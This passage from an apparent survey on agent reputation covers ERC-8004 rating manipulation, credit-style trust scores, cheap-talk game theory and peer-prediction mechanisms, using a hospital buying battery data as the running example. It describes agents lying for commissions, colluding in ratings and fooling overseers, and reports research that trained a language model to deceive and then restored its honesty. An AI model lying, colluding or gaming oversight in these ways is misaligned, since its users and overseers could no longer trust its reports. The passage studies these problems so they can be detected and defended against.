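Flagged reviewers also didn't always push scores up. The researchers recalculated mean scores without their ratings for agents that had other ratings as well. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by 15.9 points among agents with a working registration file and a declared service, as one would expect if developers were promoting their own agents. On BSC, however, they had lowered the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base they had hardly changed it. The largest BSC group gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of its ratings, which would be odd for promotion. It may have been an automated scoring service using many accounts.

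For the research agent, the reviewers' motives matter less than whether they are independent. If one company runs an honest scoring program from 20 accounts, its opinion should still count only once. The flags are therefore more useful as a warning against adding up ratings than for identifying cheats.

### The designers' answer

The designers never offered the overall mean as a measure of trust. Xiong and colleagues sent them the findings and revised the paper after hearing back. According to the paper, the specification provides three defences: users choose which reviewers to include, they can restrict the average to one tag, and other services handle more complex scoring.

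Choosing which reviewers to trust defends well against fake identities, for the same reason as choosing one's own trusted set in EigenTrust. But the average reviewer on Ethereum rated 2.5 agents, so three typical reviewers would cover at most seven or eight of the 1,559 rated agents, and the hospital would rarely find a rating by someone it knew.

To use more of the registry, the hospital would need a service that works out which unfamiliar reviewers to believe. The designers expected such services to emerge, but Xiong and colleagues write that the reviewer-reputation layer doesn't exist yet. Helixa, a company, ignores the mean rating and computes its own scores for agents on Base, but only its users benefit. A scoring service also has to start from the same ratings, most of which have no evidence attached. If a few operators supply 87 per cent of an honest service's input, a better formula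 can't make up for the lack of independent reviewers.

The criticism and the reply are largely compatible. ERC-8004 works as a public record, and users with trusted reviewers can read it safely. It offers little to users without trusted reviewers, who need a registry most.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard:

- A shared test of whether a registered agent is active, so that search tools can hide empty entries.
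- A list of tags that fixes the unit and range of each and says whether higher is better, plus one standard tag for overall quality.
- A default score that uses a median or a trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme ratings) and limits each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- A link from each rating to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least separate totals for ratings with and without such evidence.
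- A cost that rises with a rating's influence, such as a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- A default Sybil filter, with limits on the total influence of reviewers who share a funder.

The fixed scales and the limit on extreme values are simple to implement, and some developers have already built local versions. One variant of the registry software accepts only ratings from 0 to 100. These changes would stop a single extreme rating from distorting an average, but an attacker could still buy hundreds of ordinary-looking ratings for a dollar.

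Requiring proof of payment would make fake ratings more expensive, but it would discourage slander more than self-promotion. If C wanted to slander D's agent, it would have to buy something from D for each bad rating, so D would at least earn money from the attack. If D wanted to praise its own agent, it could open a new account, pay itself $5 and get nearly all of it back. The requirement would also create problems for honest users. A public link between ratings and payments would show the hospital's competitors where it buys its data, and free services could get no grounded ratings unless the registry also accepted proof of a task.

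Even with proof of payment and a deposit, the hospital may still not know for two years whether D's answer was right.

Limits per funder would have kept the 20 BSC reviewers from counting as 20 separate reviewers. They would also make honest customers of one exchange share a single limit, and a careful attacker could avoid it by using several exchanges. AgentValve's limits don't require anyone to guess who controls which account, but they depend on trust links between agents, which ERC-8004 doesn't record.

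### Scores from known issuers

The research agent could also rely on a few organisations it already knows instead of thousands of strangers. Suppose a testing laboratory compares 50 of D's battery figures with its own measurements and signs a statement that 47 matched. Hu and Rong call such a statement a brief. If the research agent fully trusted the laboratory, it could put 47 successes and 3 failures into the Beta formula and get 0.92, above the hospital's threshold of 0.8. Fake reviewers couldn't change this result, and a statement about battery data wouldn't raise D's reputation for exchange-rate data. But somebody has to pay for the tests, and D can change its model or its records the day after they end.

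The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) applies the same idea to general scores. It describes how users of AGTP, a proposed protocol for communication among agents, would verify an agent's identity and judge its behaviour. Hood models the scores on those of credit bureaus, which collect people's payment histories and sell credit scores to lenders.

The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Revision 03, dated 30 October 2026, is an individual submission that is not on track to become a standard, and it expires on 3 May 2027. Hood describes it as an early draft in which the scoring method is still a placeholder.

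The draft sorts agents into three tiers by how well their identity is verified. A "verified" agent has passed a cryptographic check, such as one showing that its developer controls a certain internet domain. Verified agents can make payments and work across organisations. An "org-asserted" agent names an organisation without proof, and an "experimental" agent is for testing only.

An issuer calculates a separate behaviour score from 0 to 1 and signs it together with the time of calculation. According to revision 02, from June 2026, a new agent should start between 0.4 and 0.6, and a verified agent can have a low score if it behaves badly. The user must check the signature and the time, and must not base decisions on a score from an issuer it doesn't recognise. Ten thousand new identities that vouch for one another would therefore have no effect unless a recognised issuer counted their ratings.

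Hood accepts that the protocol couldn't stop a compromised issuer from giving any agent under its authority any score. He suggests comparing several independent issuers and publicly logging the scores they issue. An issuer may keep its formula secret, as credit-scoring companies do, although the draft recommends that it publish a description. If D paid the issuer for its score, the hospital would have to question the issuer's motives as well as D's.

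The June revision also recommends maximum ages for scores: 24 hours for a simple query, five minutes for an action that changes something elsewhere and 30 seconds for a purchase. These limits would let an issuer withdraw its support quickly after a known incident. But the timestamp shows only when the issuer calculated the score. A score calculated ten seconds ago could rest on battery data that nobody has checked for two years.

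Peer ratings have hardly any role in the draft so far. Hood reserves a component of the score for them but leaves how to collect them to other documents, and this component is empty in the June revision's sample score. The component for past behaviour counts things like breaches of permissions, overspent budgets, rejected work and time in service. If D's agent stayed within its permissions but gave the hospital a false failure rate, and the hospital accepted it, none of these counts would get worse.

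## Will an agent report truthfully when its interests partly diverge from the receiver's?

Suppose C's agent has a verified identity, good battery records and no fake reviewers. Its developer still earns a commission on the battery, and its answer is still *cheap talk*, a message that costs nothing to send and that the receiver can't verify before acting. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey. In their model, a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver doesn't, but the receiver takes the action that affects them both. When their interests partly diverge, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

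### Why exact answers fail and vague ones work

Suppose the hospital must decide what share of its battery order to spend on the model that pays C a commission. The best share for the hospital, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and C knows its value. If the hospital chooses a share a, it loses (a − θ)² and C loses (a − θ − b)². C therefore always wants the share to be b higher than θ, where b is C's *bias*. Let b be 0.05.

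If the hospital took C's figures at face value, C would report 0.45 when the best share was 0.40. The hospital knows about the commission, so it would subtract 0.05. C would expect this and report 0.50 instead. Whatever correction the hospital applies, C gains by adding a little more, so the hospital can't rely on an exact figure.

Now suppose C can only answer "low", "medium" or "high". The hospital takes "low" to mean a share below 0.133, "medium" to mean 0.133 to 0.467, and "high" to mean anything above that. It chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. If the best share is 0.40, C would like the hospital to choose 0.45. "Medium" gives C 0.15 less than it wants, but "high" gives it 0.28 more, so C does best by telling the truth. Vague answers keep C truthful because switching even to the next answer would move the hospital's choice too far.

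The boundaries have to fall where C is indifferent between two answers. At 0.133, C wants a share of 0.183, which is exactly halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. If the boundary were anywhere else, C would lie when the best share was close to it. Writing tᵢ for the boundaries in order, the condition is

tᵢ + b = (tᵢ₋₁ + 2tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/4,

which means that each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. With n ranges, these extra lengths add up to 2bn(n − 1), and they have to fit into a total length of 1. When b is 0.05, three ranges use up 0.6 and four would need 1.2, so C can send at most three different messages. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three gives lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. When b is 0.25, two ranges would already use up the whole length, so C can't convey anything.

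The table gives the results for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the hospital's average loss.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Hospital's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

A modest conflict of interest therefore makes C's reports much less informative. With a bias of 0.05, the hospital would do better to let C choose the share, because the share would be off by only 0.05 each time. The same reasoning applies when C reports on another agent instead of a battery.

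The ranges also differ in width. An answer of "low" lets the hospital place the best share in a range 0.133 wide, while "high" covers more than half of the scale. So an answer against C's interest is more precise than one that serves it. Even if C replies with a figure to two decimal places, the research agent should read it as one of three messages.

Three messages is the maximum, and the hospital may learn less. There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the hospital ignores C and C therefore has no reason to answer carefully. Both sides prefer the three messages, but they have to come to interpret them the same way. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, mention experiments in which two learning agents with this kind of payoff did settle on the equilibrium that was best for both. They also proved that with many possible states and actions,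 deciding whether a receiver can gain anything from listening is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for all cases. A research agent can't expect to work out how informative every exchange can be as easily as in the battery example.

### When C's motives are uncertain

The hospital needs to know b to interpret C's answer. If C wanted the largest possible order regardless of the battery's quality, it would always send whichever message produced the larger order, and the hospital would learn nothing from C's messages.

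C might still compare two batteries honestly if it earned the same commission on both, because it would have no reason to name the worse one. But *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) shows that honesty based on indifference is fragile. If C might earn slightly more on one battery, and the hospital doesn't know which, C will name the one that pays more, whatever its records show. Barton found that communication can survive if the sender also cares a little about the truth, provided this outweighs its private reasons. A small reward for accuracy could therefore keep C honest when it is nearly indifferent, as long as the hospital can eventually check the answer.

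### Building credibility and spending it

Repeated dealings give an agent a reason to be honest that a single exchange doesn't. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it benefits from exploiting that credibility. Benabou and Laroque developed this idea in 1992. In Morris's (1997) summary of their model, a biased adviser sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

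Suppose C earns a $1 profit from one question each month and values each month's profit at 0.95 of the previous month's. If the hospital would drop C immediately after a lie, C would lose future profits worth $19 today, so it should lie only when the lie earns more than that. If the hospital takes two years to discover the lie, C keeps its customer in the meantime and loses only about $5.50, so a much smaller gain is enough to make lying worthwhile.

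A long record of correct answers to ordinary questions may therefore not predict honesty when a large commission is at stake. Suppose the research agent thinks C is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist that answers every ordinary question correctly but lies whenever a large commission is at stake. After 99 correct answers to ordinary questions, the Beta formula gives C a reliability of 0.99. But an honest agent and an opportunist would both have produced this record, so the odds that C is honest are still even. The chance of a true answer when a large commission is at stake is therefore 0.5.

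A much shorter record can be more useful if C had something to gain by lying. Suppose an opportunist would lie on half the questions that carried a moderate commission. It would have a 1 in 32 chance of answering five of them truthfully, so five correct answers would raise the probability that C is honest from 50 to 97 per cent.

A separate count for questions on which C earns a commission is therefore worth keeping, even though it grows slowly. The research agent should also, where it can, limit what C could gain from any single lie to less than the value of C's future business. For example, the hospital could split a large battery order into several smaller ones and check the results of each before placing the next. That won't help much if checking takes two years, or if C's developer plans to retire C and has no future business to protect.

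### How a reputation can suppress the truth

Concern for reputation can also make an honest agent lie. Morris studied a good adviser, who cares only about how well the receiver does now and later, and a bad adviser, who always wants a higher action. The receiver can't tell them apart at first, but it learns the truth after each decision and revises its opinion of the adviser.

Suppose half of all data agents secretly take commissions and always call the battery good. The others are honest, and their records point to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Good and bad batteries are equally common. If an honest agent correctly calls the battery good, the hospital's estimate of the probability that it is honest falls from 50 to 44 per cent, because all paid agents would call a good battery good, but only 80 per cent of honest ones would. If the agent calls the battery bad, the hospital concludes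 that it is honest, even if the battery later proves to be good.

An honest agent with good news about the battery has to choose between helping the hospital now and keeping its influence over later decisions. Morris found that if the current decision is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser always tells the truth. If the decision matters too little, no information gets through, because the honest agents would all call the battery bad to protect their reputations and the paid agents would copy them.

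Low-risk trials are therefore an even worse test of a newcomer's motives than they first seemed, because honest agents may distort their answers to avoid looking biased.

How concern for reputation affects an adviser's honesty depends on what the receiver suspects. Morris found that a good adviser has a reason to suppress only very surprising findings if the receiver worries that an adviser may be honest but incompetent. D's agent, for example, might hold back its figure of 5 per cent if everyone expected 2, because a figure so far from expectations is more likely to come from poor records. If the receiver instead fears that an informed adviser may be biased, but in no particular direction, no answer looks suspicious, and concern for reputation gives the adviser a reason to tell the truth.

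### When a second source helps

The hospital could ask B as well as C. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies a decision-maker who compares the reports of two experts. The experts first choose what information to collect, and the decision-maker sees their choices. Each expert then privately observes the result and sends a report.

If both experts run the same test, they see the same result, so if their reports conflict, at least one of them lied. The decision-maker can't tell which, so it needs a single response to conflicting reports that would leave either expert worse off than if it had told the truth, whatever the true result was. Sobel's argument for cross-checking in *Giving and Receiving Advice* (2013) assumes that the punishment can be arbitrarily harsh. Atakan and colleagues prove that, for the test the experts themselves would most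 like to run, such a response always exists and the decision-maker would be willing to carry it out.

In the battery example, suppose that B also earns a commission and wants the share to be 0.05 too high. The hospital could threaten to buy none of the batteries if the two reports differed, which would hurt B and C equally. It could also use a milder rule and follow the lower of the two reports. Then, if B tells the truth, C gains nothing by exaggerating and loses by reporting a lower share. The same holds for B if C tells the truth, so both can report the exact share, which neither could credibly do alone.

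B and C have the same interests here, and so do the experts in the main model of Atakan and colleagues. Shared interests alone don't defeat cross-checking, because each expert decides what to report on its own and risks being contradicted. But if B and C collude by agreeing to add 0.05, their reports match, the cross-check fails, and the hospital buys exactly as much as they want. Shared interests are dangerous because they make collusion attractive. B and C might even exaggerate by the same amount without communicating, if one company controls them both or if they are similar models with similar instructions.

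The research agent should therefore ask B and C at the same time and keep their answers private. Atakan and colleagues cite Krishna and Morgan's result that two fully informed experts can't both be relied on to reveal everything if they speak one after the other. In Atakan and colleagues' model, asking the experts in turn does no harm as long as the decision-maker tells the second nothing about the first one's answer.

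Cross-checking helps the research agent detect lies, but it requires the sources to have some evidence in common. The agent also needs the independent witnesses described earlier, because their separate evidence helps it average out honest mistakes. Different parties should control the sources in either case. The research agent could ask B and C for the failures in the same batch of 500 batteries, where honest answers should agree, and separately ask for failures in their other records.

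Even then, the decision-maker may get only the information that its sources prefer to reveal. In one of Atakan and colleagues' examples, the decision-maker starts with a 45 per cent belief that a certain state is true. The experts choose a test that moves this belief to either 30 or 60 per cent, and they report the result honestly. They would not have honestly reported the result of a test that fully revealed the state. If the experts' interests are wholly opposed to the decision-maker's, adding a second expert does not help.

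Honest errors also weaken cross-checking. If B and C sometimes misread their records, conflicting reports no longer prove that anyone lied, and refusing to buy after every mismatch would be expensive. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looked for equilibria that hold up under many beliefs about such errors. In these equilibria, reports again convey only ranges, and with the same biases, full honesty is unachievable however many possible states there are.

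Lu's results favour consulting senders with small and opposite biases. D, which may sell a competing battery, could therefore be a better second source than B. D wants the hospital to buy less of C's battery, so any joint lie that pleased C would hurt D. The two would struggle to agree on one unless C paid D.

### Would the hospital really stop listening?

Repeated dealings keep C honest only if C expects the hospital to punish a lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) examines whether that expectation is reasonable. In its model, the same sender and receiver face a new question in every round, and the truth becomes known each time. If both are patient enough, the receiver can in principle get honest answers forever by threatening to ignore the sender permanently after a single lie.

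But carrying out this threat would also deprive the hospital of C's records, so after a lie, both sides would do better to forget it and start again. If C foresees this, the threat won't deter it. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore accept only *renegotiation-proof* equilibria, in which the players never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. They prove that if there is some conflict of interest and each state calls for a different action, no such equilibrium gives the receiver close to its ideal outcome, because it has to give up something to keep the sender honest.

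Suppose the hospital asks C each month whether a new battery is good enough to buy. Two-thirds of the batteries aren't, and C always wants the answer to be yes. In a single exchange, the hospital would ignore C, buy nothing and be right two-thirds of the time. If it could make a permanent threat that C believed, it would always be right. In the efficient renegotiation-proof equilibria, it can be right at most five-sixths of the time. In the best case, C tells the truth, and the hospital follows C's answer three-quarters of the time and buys the battery whatever C says the rest of the time, so the unnecessary purchases in effect reward C for its honesty.

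The hospital can concede less when the conflict is small. In the battery-order example with a bias of 0.05, Kivinen and Kuzmics's construction requires it to buy roughly 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points more than the best share each time. In return, it learns exactly what that share is. This excess is far smaller than the typical 13-point error from a single exchange with three messages. With a bias of 0.25, where C can convey nothing in a single exchange, the smallest workable concession is about 6 points.

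The hospital can punish C for lying without ignoring its reports. If C's bias is 0.05, the hospital would withdraw its concession for a time and treat any report above about 0.90 as 0.90. C would then be worse off than before, even if it lied as well as it could. The hospital would be no worse off and would have no reason to relent, so the punishment is credible, unlike a threat to ignore C permanently.

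Kivinen and Kuzmics first assume that both players observe each other's full strategies after every round. They then show that most of their results still hold if the players observe only the true state, the message and the action. But the hospital would see the true state only after two years.

They also assume that the receiver has no other source, like a minister who can't replace the one official who has all the information. This is true of the hospital only if C alone has the relevant records. If B or D could supply nearly the same data, the hospital would lose little by dropping C, so C would have good reason to believe a threat to do so. An alternative supplier can therefore keep C honest even if the hospital rarely buys from that supplier.

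## Do agents rate each other honestly when they gain from the result?

An alternative supplier can keep C honest only if the research agent knows which alternatives are good, and to find out, the research agent will often have to ask other agents. Those agents face no direct penalty for a false rating either. The ones that know the most about battery data are usually buyers or sellers of it, so their developers may gain or lose from D's reputation.

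### What a rater stands to gain

In *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, Jurca and Faltings give three reasons why a self-interested agent wouldn't rate others honestly. Any rating gives competitors useful information, so the agent would rather say nothing. Honest praise slightly lowers its own standing relative to the agent it praises. A false complaint raises its relative standing. If agent E sells battery data and has found its competitor D's data excellent, E gains by keeping quiet and may gain more by calling D unreliable.

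Two agents can also trade good ratings, which helps both businesses without either giving anything up. The sellers of the fake painting on eBay got some of their ratings this way.

How a system calculates scores can add to these motives. *Perceptions and Truth* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) distinguishes absolute scores from proportional ones, which make agents compete for a fixed total. EigenTrust scores are proportional, so whatever D loses goes to other agents, possibly including E. With Beta scores, a complaint against D leaves E's score unchanged, although E may still win some of D's customers.

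Naghizadeh and Liu model each participant as wanting some mixture of an accurate view of others and a flattering reputation for itself. A pure buyer wants only the accurate view, and a pure seller wants only the reputation. The research agent should therefore give more weight to raters that buy battery data but don't sell it. They have less reason to lie about D, though they may not bother to rate it.

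### Retaliation and inflated ratings

Naghizadeh and Liu note that many buyers on shopping sites leave no rating, and that those who leave one may lean towards praise. Where sellers can also rate buyers, fear of retaliation could cause both. Suppose E complains about D, and D responds with a bad rating that costs E $8 in lost business. E gains nothing by warning others, so it would rather stay silent, or praise D and hope for praise in return. On the ERC-8004 registries, where almost anyone can rate anyone, D would pay a few cents to post its bad rating.

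A registry could keep both ratings sealed until both sides have submitted them or a deadline has passed. Neither side could then respond to the other's rating, although D could still retaliate after their next deal. If only buyers could leave ratings, sellers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating, but they would get no warning about buyers who don't pay.

Inflated ratings still contain some information. Suppose good agents succeed 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 30 per cent, and raters praise every success and three-quarters of failures. Good agents then get 95 per cent praise and bad agents 82.5 per cent. If the research agent treated these figures as success rates, both kinds would pass the hospital's threshold of 0.8.

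Praise is now only 1.15 times as likely for a good agent as for a bad one, compared with 2.7 times if raters were honest. A complaint is still 3.5 times as likely for a bad agent, because raters suppress the same share of complaints about both kinds. The research agent should take complaints seriously and mostly ignore praise. Since complaints are now rare, it needs roughly seven times as many ratings to tell good agents from bad. If raters fear some agents more than others, the number of complaints also becomes misleading, because the most feared agents will have the fewest.

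### Paying raters for predicting one another

In a later paper, *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings state that self-interested agents report the truth only when explicit rewards offset what they could gain by lying. Deciding which reports to reward is difficult when nobody can check them.

Their earlier proposal uses broker agents that buy and sell ratings. A broker pays for a report only if it matches the next report about the same agent. In a simulation with 10,000 trading agents, the 1 per cent that lied ended up poorer than the truthful agents.

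This rule rewards honesty only if a rater expects the next rater to have a similar experience. Suppose 90 per cent of agents are good and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 30 per cent of the time. A rater who sees an agent fail will probably blame bad luck, because most agents are good, and the next rater still has a 66 per cent chance of seeing that agent succeed. The first rater would therefore earn more by falsely reporting a success.

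Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoid this problem with *peer prediction*, which pays raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports. The rater only has to report what it saw. The system works out what an honest rater with that experience would expect another rater to report, and scores this forecast against the other rater's actual report. Miller and colleagues showed that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by lying while the others are honest.

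Suppose good and bad agents are equally common, with the same success rates of 0.8 and 0.3. After a success, the probability that the agent is good is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.727. The rater therefore expects another rater to see a success with probability

0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664.

After a failure, the probability that the agent is good is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.222, and the same calculation gives 0.411. The system then pays the rater according to the score

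1 − (x − q)²,

where x is 1 if the other rater reports a success and 0 otherwise, and q is the forecast implied by the rater's own report. If the rater really expects a success with probability p, its average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)². Its report affects only the last term, which is zero if it tells the truth. A lie therefore costs (0.664 − 0.411)², or about 0.064.

| What the rater saw | Average score if it tells the truth | Average score if it lies | Score if everyone always reports success |
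|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.777 | 0.713 | 0.887 |
| Failure | 0.758 | 0.694 | 0.887 |

The first two columns of scores assume that the other rater is honest. If C's agent could gain $10 by slandering D, a full score of 1 would have to be worth about $157 to deter it. The operator can reduce the payments without changing anyone's incentives by subtracting 0.56 from every score, since no score in this example is lower. An honest rating would then earn about $33 on average, which is still a lot for rating an answer that may have cost a dollar. In an earlier working paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balanced the budget by charging each payment to someone other than the rater whose report it depends on.

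### When one rater's experience says little about another's

Peer prediction requires much larger rewards as good and bad agents become more alike. If bad agents succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, a lie would lower an agent's score by only 0.0023, so a full score would have to be worth about 440 times the gain from lying.

The incentive to rate honestly disappears once everyone knows how reliable D is. If D always has an 80 per cent chance of success, a rater that sees one more failure learns nothing about what the next rater will see. Its forecast stays at 80 per cent, so it loses nothing by lying. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language-model agents for research in economic theory, describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed for a similar reason. The scheme scored each grader against a quantity independent of what that grader had seen. An internal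 reviewer rejected it because it couldn't reward honesty.

An agent may also serve some clients better than others. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* warns that these payments may then fail to make honesty the best strategy. If D gives good data to E and poor data to the hospital, the research agent's honest complaint may look like a bad prediction.

Having two raters check the same answer is better than having them check different answers from the same agent. Suppose 80 per cent of D's answers are right and each rater judges an answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. A rater who finds the answer right expects the other to call it right with probability 0.88, while one who finds it wrong expects this with probability 0.35. A lie now lowers the rater's expected score by 0.28, so a full score needs to be worth only about 3.5 times the gain from lying.

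This requires raters who can check the answer soon. Whoever runs the scheme doesn't need to know the truth, but the raters need some evidence of it. If nobody can tell for two years how many batteries failed, the payments will reward raters for agreeing about something else in the meantime, such as how plausible the figure looks.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

The last column of the table shows another weakness. If every rater always reports success, nobody learns anything from the ratings, but each rater earns 0.887, more than honest raters do. A rater who honestly reported a failure while the others kept reporting success would get 0.653, so none of them has a reason to stop.

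Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this by comparing reports on several tasks. In the simplest version, the system pays a rater as follows:

1. It gives the rater one point if its report on an agent matches another rater's report on the same agent.
2. It takes one point away if the rater's report on a second agent matches the other rater's report on a third.

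Raters who always report success gain a point and lose a point, so they earn nothing. In the example, honest raters agree about the same agent 63 per cent of the time and about different agents 50.5 per cent of the time, so they earn 0.125 points on average. A false complaint reduces a rater's earnings by 0.23 points, and false praise reduces them by 0.28. To deter both, the operator must make a point worth at least 4.4 times what a rater gains from lying. If the operator also adds a point to every payment so that nobody ever owes money, it pays about five times that gain for each honest rating.

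The average reward for careful checking is 2(2p − 1)²hl, where p is the accuracy of both raters and h and l are the shares of good and bad answers. If both raters are 90 per cent accurate, the reward is 0.20 points when one answer in five is bad, but only 0.013 when one in a hundred is. Raters would therefore have little reason to look for the one false answer in a hundred that earns C a commission.

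Exact matching also works badly for grades. Two raters using a five-point scale can earn more by both reporting 1 whenever they think the grade should be 1 or 2. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) examined 325,523 assessments that students on 17 online courses gave one another. For most questions with three or more possible grades, the condition that makes exact matching safe didn't hold.

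The *correlated agreement* mechanism counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Grades of 1 and 2 would then usually match, so raters gain nothing by reporting both as the same grade. No joint strategy earns more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the evidence earns less. The operator must know which grades tend to occur together, or learn it from a large number of reports. The mechanism does not always guarantee *strict* truthfulness, where every lie reduces the rater's reward. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a sufficient condition for this, which is that no two grades match exactly the same set of other grades. If two grades do, a rater can swap them without losing any reward.

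Another approach pays raters according to *mutual information*, a measure of how much one rater's reports reveal about another's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) points out that the standard measure, Shannon's, cannot be estimated without bias from a finite number of reports, although an alternative based on determinants can. All of these methods need several raters with overlapping tasks. Rated agents on Ethereum's ERC-8004 registry averaged two ratings each, so the methods would rarely have enough data there.

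### What collusion still breaks

Raters can collude even when they don't know whose reports the system will compare with theirs, although Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that not knowing prevents it. Suppose C's developer and its partners agree to praise all their allies and criticise all their rivals. If half of the agents they rate are allies, their reports always match on the same agent and match half the time on different agents. They earn 0.5 points per rating, four times as much as honest raters, without checking anything, and the operator rewards them even for false criticism of D.

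A member earns more by following the list than by rating honestly once the group makes up more than a fifth of all raters. This assumes that pairing is random and that alliances have nothing to do with quality. Following the list then earns 0.5 points against another member and nothing, on average, against an outsider, while honest rating earns 0.125 points against an honest outsider and nothing against a member. One developer could reach a fifth by registering fake identities.

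Raters may also coordinate by accident. Shnayder and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' objection that raters can do better by agreeing on a signal other than the intended one. If E's and G's agents run on the same language model and both guess instead of checking, their shared guesses will look like informative agreement.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted rater also judges each task. This works against constant praise because raters who always praise earn nothing from one another, so even a rare comparison with a trusted rater makes honesty the better choice. A small chance isn't enough when everyone else follows a shared list, because a rater would then do better by being honest only if trusted raters supplied more than four-fifths of the comparisons.

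### Checking some ratings directly

Agreement among colluders doesn't affect what a laboratory finds when it tests D's answer. Gao and colleagues suggested checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh considered this very wasteful, but in their setting a check takes about as much work as the task itself, and the raters are online workers who put down no deposit.

Deposits make occasional checks much more effective. Suppose honest ratings are right 90 per cent of the time, and a laboratory checks 5 per cent of all ratings. A rater that reports the opposite of what it found raises its chance of being wrong from 10 to 90 per cent. If it forfeits a $250 deposit when a check finds its rating wrong, misreporting adds 0.05 × 0.8 × $250 = $10 to its expected loss, enough to cancel a $10 gain. Honest raters would lose an average of $1.25 per rating through their own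 mistakes, which the operator could offset with a flat payment of that amount. If each check costs $100, the checks and payments together cost $6.25 per rating, compared with $33 for peer prediction in the earlier example.

The battery delay makes this more expensive. If C values money a month from now at 0.95 of its value today, a loss in two years counts for only 29 per cent as much as a loss today. The deposit would have to be about $860, and the operator would have to hold it for two years.

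*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes recording how thoroughly each piece of work was verified, so that a router can give more weight to stronger checks. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate according to automated tests. Another has completed 30 security audits with an 85 per cent success rate according to expert reviewers. The proposed system would prefer the second agent for a new security audit.

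Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that agents and verifiers may collude on false approvals. They recommend assigning verifiers at random and cross-checking important work. Two randomly chosen verifiers would both be corrupt about once in a hundred cases if a tenth of all verifiers were corrupt, but one time in four if half were. The proposal is conceptual and untested.

### Peer prediction with language models

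Ratings by language-model agents often include written explanations, which are harder to compare than a simple "success" or "failure". *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends peer prediction to free text. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so its score is high if its answer helps the expert predict what others say.

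Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

Small experts were also better at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models they scored were much larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers. Peer prediction scores with a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated negatively with correctness (−0.16), while direct grades from a model of that size correlated positively (0.24). The method is therefore most useful when no strong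 and trustworthy judge is available.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.66 in science and mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, −0.56 in general knowledge and 0.33 in other subjects. Finding a battery's failure rate requires looking up a fact rather than reasoning through a problem, so scores may be a poor guide to accuracy on that question.

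The theory behind the method considers only a model that deceives on its own. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers scored better when two of the four participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask an overseer model whether two responses come from the same source, rather than which is better. They score the responses by how well the overseer tells real pairs from shuffled ones. An agent that distorts its own response can only weaken the link to the source, so distortion can't raise its score. When they altered responses to fool the overseer, this method distinguished faithful from problematic content with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared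 with 0.54 to 0.67 for overseers that judged quality (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

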